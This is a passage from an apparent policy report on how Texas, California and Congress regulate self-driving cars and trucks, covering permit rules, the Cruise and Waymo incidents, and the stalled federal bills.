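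The department can suspend a company at once for failing to update its paperwork, but it has to follow a slower process for dangerous driving. It must find that a car is in unsafe condition and endangers the public, which the law defines as having caused, or being likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then sends the company a notice with its evidence and a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company does not fix it, the department issues a decision. The company can ask the department for a review within ten days, and if it loses, it can demand a hearing before a separate state office. If that hearing does not take place within 60 days, the company gets its authorisation back automatically.

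TxDMV has said it is unlikely to act on cases below the injury threshold. A stalled robotaxi that delays traffic for half an hour would probably fall below it, as would many of the 2023 complaints.

An earlier version of the bill, which the Senate Research Center (2025) summarised in April, was stricter. It would have let the department consider a company's traffic tickets and act against a company that falsely certified it had fixed a fault. It would also have covered driverless research trips. The final law, as the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes it, includes none of these provisions.

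The law also helped companies. It confirmed that a self-driving truck does not need anyone with a commercial driving licence. It treats robotaxi operators as ride-hailing companies under the state system that House Bill 100 created, but exempts their cars from the usual four-door requirement. That helps Tesla, whose Cybercab has two doors. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported in September that passengers in these cars cannot take control in an emergency.

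### Who wanted the new law

*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), from EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, links the rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency workers. The requirement for an emergency plan does fit the complaints from Austin, but Nichols did not mention a crash or a complaint in his statement of intent. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, written for a House committee, refers only to "issues in the governance" of the vehicles. The worst of Austin's complaints were also 18 months old when Nichols filed the bill.

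The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) shows that General Motors, Waymo, Uber, the truck developer Kodiak and the Texas Trucking Association supported the bill at the Senate hearing on April 2, 2025. The City of Houston and two road safety groups also supported it. Tesla and the industry's national association took no side, and one campaigner against toll roads opposed it. The companies that supported the bill probably did not expect it to hurt them.

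They also had reason to fear stricter rules. Terry Canales, a Democrat in the House, had filed a bill to create a permit system (Canales, in *H.B. No. 3837*). House Bill 4402, which would have required a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle, cleared the House transport committee that spring, just as the first driverless trucks went into service.

Nichols's bill passed the Senate but died on the House calendar in May, according to LegiScan's *TX SB2425* (2025). House members then added most of it to a bill about truck drivers on third reading, one of the last steps before a final vote. That bill ensured that a haulage firm could install safety equipment in a contractor's truck without making the driver look like an employee. Its official statement of purpose did not mention robotaxis, even after it passed.

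The industry's wish for clear rules therefore seems the best explanation for why a law passed in 2025. Trucking firms in the industry had the most to gain from a statement that no licensed driver was necessary. The incidents help to explain the emergency plan. They may have mattered more than the documents suggest, since witness lists don't record what legislators said in private, but the companies did not have to be shamed into accepting the law.

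### School buses in Austin

The incidents that alarmed parents came after the vote. Waymo began offering rides in Austin through Uber's app in March 2025. During the school year that started that August, cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded Waymo cars driving past while children were getting on or off, with the bus's red lights flashing and its stop sign out. Texas, like every other state, requires drivers to stop. By late November the district had counted 19 violations, in which nobody was hurt.

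The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running, and the company refused. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall involved filing a notice with the federal road safety agency and updating the software, and the cars stayed in service. The district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

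Texas had already passed a law giving a state agency power over companies like Waymo, but the agency could not use that power yet because companies did not need authorisation until May. The pressure on Waymo came from a school district with cameras and from federal officials. A car that passes a stopped school bus might well meet the state's new test, since a child could be crossing. But Waymo would have a chance to correct the fault before the state could restrict its cars, so the outcome might not have been very different if the agency had been able to use its power.

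In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), a researcher named Topcu argues that the state should certify how cars behave over time, including in situations they have never met, instead of only when companies first put them on the road. The Texas Senate's transport committee is now studying how the new law works. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told the committee in August that three months was too short to judge the law. Its testimony, published as *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), recommended collecting good data on the department's review of complaints, which would be useful to either side.

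### What the public thinks

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers about self-driving cars for a decade. In early 2017, 78% said they would be afraid to ride in one. The share fell to 63% by the end of that year, then rose to 73% in the survey after Herzberg's death.

The Tempe crash seems to have raised the share of drivers who feared self-driving cars by about ten points, reversing two-thirds of the drop during 2017. That share later fell, rose again to 68% in early 2023, and was 61% in 2025, when 13% said they would trust the cars. Waymo's expansion has not yet persuaded most drivers, although its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

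In the latest poll, from June 2026, Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). This is compatible with AAA's numbers, since people can approve of a technology they would not yet use themselves.

None of these surveys measures how much the issue matters to voters. A majority of drivers told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars in every year that Arizona and Texas kept their permissive laws, yet legislators seem to have faced no political consequences for keeping them. Most people could also avoid what they feared by not ordering a robotaxi, though a driverless truck on the motorway is harder to avoid.

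### The dispute over driverless trucks

Aurora, a company that builds self-driving systems for lorries, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. It had covered 1,200 driverless miles when CCJ's *Texas proposes driverless truck ban as Uber Freight, Hirschbach partnership takes off* reported on House Bill 4402, a proposed ban on driverless trucks. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, campaigned hard for the bill, calling it critical and saying Aurora was endangering motorists (Teamsters, 2025). Brent Taylor, a regional union leader, told The Dallas Express that "out-of-state billionaires" were stealing the livelihoods of hundreds of thousands of Texans.

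The union's representatives described both House Bill 4402 and Nichols's bill as crucial, although Nichols's would let trucks run with no one on board. House Bill 4402 never became law, but provisions from Nichols's bill did, and they state explicitly that a self-driving vehicle needs no human driver.

Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat in May 2025 only because Paccar, which made the trucks, asked it to. By August the company had also begun running trucks between the Fort Worth area and El Paso, according to state task force notes from TxDOT (2025). It planned to continue to Phoenix, and Arizona had no rule that would keep the trucks out.

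The argument has since spread to other states. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as companies move from testing to regular service, with no federal rules for states to follow. Supporters say the trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage, while critics expect accidents and lost jobs. The Teamsters' strongest legal challenge has been in California, where they sued the motor vehicle department in August over new rules for heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). They have no equivalent target for a lawsuit in Texas or Arizona, because the legislatures there granted permission themselves. Opponents in those states have to win a vote in the legislature.

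## Self-driving cars in California

California's legislature left most of the rules for self-driving cars to a state agency, which is why the Teamsters could sue one. In September 2012, Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 1298 at Google's headquarters. Google had about a dozen self-driving cars on the road, and few Californians had seen one. The law let companies test the cars in public with a trained driver in the seat. It required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to set the conditions for any use beyond that by January 1, 2015.

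The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 but took until 2018 to finish the rules for cars with nobody at the wheel. The driverless rules took effect on April 2, 2018, two weeks after Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona, which did not delay them.

The California law, like the Texas law of 2017, was permissive and passed while few people were paying attention, but it gave an agency authority that Texas withheld.

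### The permit ladder and the second agency

California has three main permits for self-driving vehicles. One allows testing with a safety driver, another allows testing without one, and a deployment permit allows commercial use. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a committee background paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a safety driver, down from a high of 58. Only six had received a permit to test without one.

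Under the 2018 rules, a company had to explain to police how to deal with its cars and tell local authorities where and when it would test. It needed a communication link to every driverless car. Each year it had to report its "disengagements", the times during testing when the software failed or a person had to take over. To get a deployment permit, it had to certify that its cars could obey traffic law. The DMV excluded vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds.

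A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which created the ride-hailing category in 2013. The DMV decides whether and where the cars may drive, and the commission reviews how the company will keep its passengers safe.

Waymo's recent expansion went through both agencies. Until November 21, 2025, its service area covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the Los Angeles area, mainly the city itself, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then added more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. In January 2026, Waymo (2026) asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. San Diego's transit agency and the city's taxi advisory committee protested, while 29 responses supported the request. Commission staff approved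 the plan in August (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

### Cruise in San Francisco

San Francisco had been objecting to robotaxis since well before that. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. Its letter described emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. Most of the reported failures were downtown, on streets with buses or bike lanes, or at junctions. The authority thought the true number was much higher, because many cars stopped late at night when few people were around to notice. Activists also stopped cars that year by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

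On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit, but it had no milder measure under its rules. It did not want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

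On October 2, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, drove off, and left her in the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

The DMV said that the video Cruise showed its officials ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. It also found that the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected regulators to see it in the video. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

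The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 22 days after the collision. It cited the danger the cars posed and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

Before Cruise, the DMV had taken action against only one permit holder, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. A tiny rounding error had made the software falsely detect an error in the car's estimated position, and the system shut itself off. Pony.ai got its permit back by late 2022, but only for cars with a safety driver.

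The Cruise case is the strongest evidence so far that an agency can respond to a focusing event without a new statute. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permission within weeks, while Waymo kept operating. The legislature did not pass a law on the subject until the following year.

But Cruise's conduct after the crash also made the DMV's decision easier. The DMV's rules allowed it to suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresented safety information. If Cruise had fully described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have settled for another voluntary cut in the fleet, as it had in August.

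### The vetoed truck bills and AB 1777

In 2023 the legislature tried to settle one question itself by passing Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained human operator in any self-driving vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The DMV did not yet allow self-driving vehicles that heavy, but it could change that rule without a vote in the legislature, and the Teamsters wanted to make sure drivers would stay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the grounds that the 2012 law already gave the DMV enough authority (Fredly 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). He vetoed a similar bill, Assembly Bill 2286, in 2024.

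Senate Bill 915, also from 2024, would have let cities issue their own permits for robotaxis and limit their number. It failed in the legislature.

Assembly Bill 1777 became law in 2024. It responded to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and most of it deals with driverless cars that get in their way. A company must have a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, and some cars must have equipment that lets a firefighter or police officer standing beside them talk to the company's staff. Emergency officials may move a car, have it moved, or tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. Police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law.

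AB 1777 is a clear case of layering. It did not limit how many cars companies could run or require them to employ drivers, and the bills that would have done so failed.

### What changed in April 2026

The DMV published a draft of new rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026, after three rounds of public comment. The new rules carried out AB 1777 and also changed much of what the 2018 rules covered.

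| Subject | Rules of 2018 | Rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety for commercial use | Company certifies that its cars can obey traffic law | Company must also submit a safety case, which the DMV evaluates |
| Testing before commercial use | No set mileage | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without |
| Action against a company | Suspend or revoke its permit | Also limit its fleet, area, hours or road types |
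| Crash reports to the DMV | Required during testing | Required under every permit |
| Disengagement reports | Required every year during testing | Dropped in favour of other data |
| Vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Barred | Allowed, with 500,000 miles of testing at each stage |

A safety case is a document in which a company argues, with evidence, that its vehicles are safe. It must cover 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to help assess it. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has only encouraged companies to write something similar, and they have tended to submit general descriptions of their products. California also requires companies to update the safety case and do more testing when they want to change certain conditions of their permit. For an ordinary car, the additional testing is 25,000 miles, according to the California DMV's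 *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) highlights two new powers for police and emergency services. One lets an officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation write a notice of noncompliance, since there is no driver to ticket, and leave it in the car with the registration papers. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the violation as dangerous. Covington gives July 1, 2026 as the start date for these notices, but the Assembly paper gives January 1.

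The DMV presented this as a way for police to cite the companies. But the rules set no fine or other penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough tickets. The Assembly paper points out that it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice. The officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the system depends on the company to report its own violation.

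The second new power, emergency geofencing, is stronger. A local official dealing with a fire, for example, can send companies an electronic message that marks an area as off limits. Each company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars stay.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed why emergency workers wanted faster answers. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars worked in the affected area that day. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor himself eventually contacted the head of Waymo. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency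 workers within 30 seconds.

The new rules also require a report whenever a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. San Francisco complained about this problem more than any other, but the DMV had regulated the industry for years without official data on it, learning of incidents only from social media and the news.

### Looser rules in the same package

Heavy vehicles gained the most, because the DMV ended its ban on self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more and so opened California to driverless freight. A truck company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and 500,000 without one. It can do up to 400,000 miles of each stage in other states, so a company that has tested extensively in Texas could need only 200,000 miles in California. Trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads remain barred, as do household moving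 trucks. Other trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route to places such as depots and fuel stations.

Self-driving companies also persuaded the DMV to relax parts of its draft. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the changes section by section. The draft would have required truck companies to list every route and local road they would use, but the DMV dropped this after companies objected to the work involved. The DMV also clarified that companies only have to describe how the evidence supports their safety case, not submit all of the evidence.

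The DMV ended disengagement reports in the same way. It agreed with commenters that the reports were a poor measure of safety because they counted routine and precautionary takeovers along with dangerous ones. Companies must now report system failures that force the test driver to take over, as well as some cases of hard braking during testing. These numbers are probably more useful, but researchers and reporters can't compare them with the old ones.

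This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. The DMV kept its safety case requirement despite their objection that it went further than the industry's own definition of a safety case.

The rules require remote staff to hold a valid driving licence, but the DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts. A company can therefore have people in another country assist its cars in California.

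### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

After years of testing on California freeways, Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove into closed construction zones near Phoenix six times, and on May 18 seven of them drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled its cars. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The cars began returning to freeways in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (2026).

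Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, when the company updated its software to reduce the risk. On November 9, three more cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, but the federal recall documents support the later date. At about the same time, another Waymo car drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. A video of this spread widely online.

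On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). He said the restrictions the department had imposed after the May incidents had not solved the problem.

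The DMV normally has to give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit, but the April rules let it act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. In Texas, by contrast, a company gets its authorisation back if the hearing is late.

Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes largely isolated. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued city rides and said it would keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

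Waymo also points to its own analysis, which found 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers have, as well as the 82% fall in injury crashes. The number of miles makes the general finding hard to dismiss, although the company chose the comparison. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, since the public has had freeway rides for less than a year in total. The figures also count only crashes, so they leave out cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anyone, however close they come. The DMV acted on incidents of that kind, before any road worker was hurt.

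Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision involving a Waymo car at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already fixed that fault. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and on November 30 the company still had no permanent fix for the closed lanes.

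The April rules would have allowed the DMV to go further than the freeway order. They let it immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall, which could now include every car Waymo has. The DMV has let Waymo's city service continue. In 2023 it had no formal step between a voluntary agreement and a suspension, and it now seems willing to use one, since the freeway order only narrowed Waymo's permission.

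The DMV also acted faster than it had with Cruise, two days after the Burlingame incident compared with 22 days after the Cruise collision. But the public did not learn of the order until November 17, so city officials and riders could not have known about it for almost a week.

### Whether the agency made new laws less necessary

Newsom's first veto of a truck bill is the most direct evidence that the DMV's power took the place of legislation, because he gave the DMV's authority as his reason. He might have vetoed the bill anyway, since he has often been wary of restricting the state's technology companies, but the 2012 law gave him an argument that the governor of Texas could not have used.

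The power to restrict Waymo's freeway driving also came from the 2012 law, which the April rules cite as their legal basis. The DMV could therefore have written milder penalties into its 2018 rules, or added them soon after the trouble with Cruise, but it didn't do so until 2026. An agency with delegated authority can act on one company in days, but it may need years to improve its general rules, which is no faster than a legislature.

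Delegated authority also let the DMV allow driverless heavy trucks against the wishes of most legislators. They had twice passed bills to keep a human in every heavy vehicle, but Newsom vetoed them, citing the authority that the DMV later used. People who want strict rules therefore cannot assume that a strong agency will adopt them. The Teamsters are suing over the DMV's decision, but to guarantee the jobs they would need a new law and a governor willing to sign it.

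Cities know a good deal about how robotaxis affect their streets. In its 2023 letter, San Francisco warned fairly accurately about what Cruise's cars would do that August, but the commission approved the expansion anyway. Three years later, it approved Waymo's plans over the protest of San Diego's transit agency. The DMV can suspend a company that endangers people, but it does not decide whether a city has too many robotaxis or whether they slow its buses.

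AB 1777 and the April rules gave local officials some say in emergencies. A fire chief can clear robotaxis from a street for as long as a fire lasts. Because Senate Bill 915 failed, the two state agencies still decide how many cars may operate and where.

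## Self-driving cars in Congress

California and Texas can regulate self-driving cars so differently because Congress has never passed a law dedicated to them. It came closest in 2017, when few Americans had ridden in one. The House approved a permissive bill almost without argument, but the bill died in the Senate.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017

Federal law already barred states from setting their own standards for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covered. States could set standards where NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had none, and it had none for how well software should drive.

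The House's SELF DRIVE Act, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), would have barred states from setting their own rules on the "design, construction, or performance" of self-driving cars, even before NHTSA had set federal standards. A state rule on these matters would have been allowed only if it was identical to a federal standard. States would have kept their powers over matters such as licensing, insurance and traffic, as long as they did not use them to unreasonably restrict the cars' design or performance.

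The bill would also have allowed more exemptions from safety standards that assume a human driver. A company that wanted to sell a car without a brake pedal, for example, needed an exemption, and NHTSA could exempt only 2,500 of its cars a year. The bill would have raised the limit for each manufacturer to 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. The manufacturer would have had to show that the exempted cars were at least as safe overall as ordinary ones, and to report their crashes.

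In return, companies would have had to give NHTSA "safety assessment certifications", with test results and an explanation of how they were dealing with safety. They would also have needed written cybersecurity and privacy plans. But the government could not have made a company wait while officials reviewed its certification, so cars could have been on the road before anyone at NHTSA had read it.

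The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 54 to 0 in July 2017. On September 6 the full House passed it without a roll call, under a procedure for uncontroversial bills that allows 40 minutes of debate. Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who sponsored it, said the drafting had involved more than 300 meetings. The participants he listed included carmakers, technology companies, disability groups and state transport officials, but not unions or consumer groups. Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat, supported the bill but wished the House could spend several hours on it. He called self-driving cars "one of the most important issues that nobody is really focused on".

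### Why the Senate bill stalled

The Senate version, the AV START Act, came from John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the commerce committee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It would have allowed 80,000 exempt cars a year and barred state rules on any subject that companies had to cover in safety reports to NHTSA. The committee approved it unanimously on October 4, 2017.

A bill can pass the Senate quickly only if no senator objects, and several did. Much of the opposition came before the Tempe crash:

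- In November 2017, Thune asked whether any senator would object to passing the bill without debate. One Republican and several Democrats blocked it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). The Republican was worried about state laws that protect car dealers, and the sponsors seem to have satisfied him.
- In December, Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, said she was "strongly opposed" and did not want untested cars on freeways.
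- On March 5, 2018, a coalition of safety groups sent Senate leaders its objections (Consumer Action's *Stringent safety requirements needed before driverless cars hit the road* (2018)).
- On March 14, Feinstein and four other Democrats wrote to Thune and Peters.
- On March 18, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg.
- On March 19, consumer and safety groups asked senators to wait until the National Transportation Safety Board had finished investigating (Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration* (2018)).

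The five senators' main complaint was that the bill would bar state safety rules indefinitely, even if NHTSA never wrote any. Their letter, published by Senator Tom Udall's office (2018), asked for a "sunset", an expiry date for the ban on state rules. They also wanted temporary exemptions, cybersecurity safeguards and protection for consumers' privacy. They presented these as problems they could solve with the sponsors.

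The crash therefore strengthened the opposition but did not create it. Waiting for the safety board's report would have killed the bill, which had to pass by the end of 2018, because the board did not report until November 2019. The crash also gave the sponsors an argument for the bill. Thune said it showed that Congress needed to update the rules, and Republican staff later proposed requiring that self-driving cars be able to detect and respond to pedestrians and cyclists, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

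A dispute over arbitration probably did more than the crash to decide the bill's fate in its last months. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wanted the bill to forbid this for self-driving cars. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* describes the demand as a consolation prize after the lawyers lost a Supreme Court case on employment arbitration in May 2018. The institute campaigns against regulation, but Thune also called the lawyers a "big part of the equation" for winning Democratic votes.

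On December 3, 2018, the sponsors released a new draft that largely met the demand. It cancelled arbitration clauses for most death or injury claims, confirmed that states could enforce their traffic laws, and set a timetable for new federal standards. The lawyers' association told senators that Monday that it could support the language on arbitration and state lawsuits. By Friday it had read the rest of the draft and opposed the bill, according to Courtney in *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*.

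Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey still had objections, and Markey insisted on a sunset clause. Jan Schakowsky, the lead Democrat on the House bill, also turned against the Senate draft. The sponsors had hoped to attach the draft to a year-end spending bill, but the Senate passed a short-term spending bill without it during a fight over President Trump's border wall.

Senate procedure made all these objections more powerful. As the Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) explains, the majority leader refused to bring up bills that were not must-pass legislation unless every senator agreed in advance to limit debate. A few senators could therefore stop the bill even if most of their colleagues wanted it.

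Low public attention helped the industry in the House, as Culpepper's theory predicts. In the Senate, lawyers, safety campaigners and cycling groups opposed the bill. They were as well organised as the carmakers, and their allies could in effect veto it. There is little sign that ordinary voters had much influence on either result.

### The crash-reporting order

Latta tried again in June 2021, but his bill did not get out of committee. That same month, NHTSA used its existing authority to order companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars or advanced driver assistance, such as systems that steer and brake while a person supervises.

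The original order required a company to report a crash within one day of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a tow truck removed the vehicle, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The company had to send an update ten days later, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues New Order on Vehicle Crash Data Collection*.

The order gave NHTSA information that states such as Texas did not collect. But it covers only crashes, and it did not require companies to do anything before putting their cars on the road.

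After the 2024 election, Reuters reported that one of Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping the order. NHTSA kept it but loosened it from June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report the others monthly. NHTSA also set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting some minor crashes and dropped the scheduled updates. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* found that the order's basic structure had survived but its duties were much lighter. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the changes for doing little about companies that fail to report.

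The order still has some force. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company running self-driving cars in Texas, after reading its crash reports and watching footage. But an agency can weaken its own order as easily as it can issue one. Congress did not vote on the 2025 changes, and California's legislature did not vote when the state's motor vehicle department allowed driverless trucks.

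### The bills of 2026

Latta introduced a third version of the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would require companies to prepare a safety case, which California also demands, and would let them build cars without steering wheels. If a company had a safety case, states could not prohibit its cars, even partially. The bill would turn NHTSA's crash reports into a permanent national database and stop states from asking companies for duplicate reports, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. California might still be able to require its new reports on cars stuck in traffic, since a stalled car is not a crash.

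| | House bill, 2017 | Senate bill, 2017–18 | House bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it would bar | Any on design, construction or performance | Those on subjects in companies' safety reports | Full or partial bans on cars that have a safety case |
| What companies would submit or prepare | Safety certification | Safety evaluation report | Safety case |
| Furthest point reached | Passed the House | Passed committee | Passed subcommittee |

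A House subcommittee approved the new bill on February 10 by only 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive reported that critics objected to its limits on state law and its weak requirements for reporting data. Unions also opposed it. In 2017, self-driving cars had been a future technology that nearly everyone could support. By 2026, the industry's expansion had created opponents, and lawmakers were hearing about blocked fire engines and truck drivers' jobs.

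Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the law that funds roads and public transport, which Congress must renew every few years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called this the perfect opportunity, but Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted to keep the issues separate. The House transport committee put self-driving provisions into its funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which also contains the ride-hailing liability amendment. The self-driving provisions cover only commercial vehicles, such as heavy trucks, because a different committee oversees NHTSA and the rules for ordinary cars.

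The truck provisions would create federal safety requirements and let the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, override some state rules. They would also require companies to report incidents and to keep a person on board driverless school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that industry has largely supported the bill. Safety groups argue that it would speed up the introduction of untested vehicles.

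Federal agencies acted without waiting for Congress. In 2026, NHTSA proposed exempting cars without manual controls from rules on equipment such as windscreen wipers and foot brakes. In June it withdrew a voluntary programme that the Biden administration had proposed, saying that few companies were likely to join and that safety groups thought it too weak. On September 3, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy whose aims include the first federal standards for how competently automated cars drive (U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

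Those standards could matter more than any of the bills. Once NHTSA sets a standard for an aspect of driving, existing law bars states from having a different one. A weak federal standard could therefore override parts of California's system without a vote in Congress. But the strategy is only a statement of intent, and writing a standard can take years.

The November elections made a new law this year very unlikely. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, noted that the full House had never voted on the transport bill and had fewer than 20 working days left. FutureSearch's *Federal AV legislation signed by January 2027*, an automated forecast, found no sign of movement on the SELF DRIVE Act by late November. Both bills will expire in January, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of the House. The truck provisions are more likely to return, because Rick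 Larsen plans to build on the existing transport bill.

### Lost opportunity or narrow escape

The stalemate left the states in control. Companies got no national permission, but most did not need it, because federal law does not prohibit self-driving cars that meet the ordinary vehicle standards. Waymo, for example, built its service with cars that have steering wheels. The stalemate most hurt companies with unusual designs, such as Zoox, whose cars have no manual controls. Zoox applied in September 2025 for an exemption that would let it charge for rides, and NHTSA had not decided by mid-2026.

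The United States has no national safety minimum for how well self-driving cars drive. Arizona's and Texas's early rules required driverless cars to meet federal standards, but those standards did not test the driving.

People who see the bill's failure in 2018 as a lost opportunity usually blame trial lawyers. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is the industry that profits when people are hurt in crashes. Waymo's injury record partly supports this argument, but the stalled bill can't explain much of the delay, since Waymo expanded without it.

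The opposing view is that the bill would have fixed the rules too early. Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2019) criticized the bill's "artificial urgency" and said broad deployment was probably decades away. That forecast now looks too slow, at least for cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco. But the five senators were right to worry about an indefinite ban on state rules, because eight years later NHTSA still has no standard for driving ability. The bills might have made the agency move faster, though federal agencies often miss such deadlines, as the FAA did with drones. In the meantime, companies could have challenged California's safety case requirement in court as a state rule on performance.

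The senators who blocked the bill avoided a serious mistake on preemption, but they also gave up protections that nobody has passed since. For example, a robotaxi app's terms may still require an injured passenger to take a claim to arbitration, which the December 2018 draft would have prevented in most cases.

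## Sidewalk delivery robots

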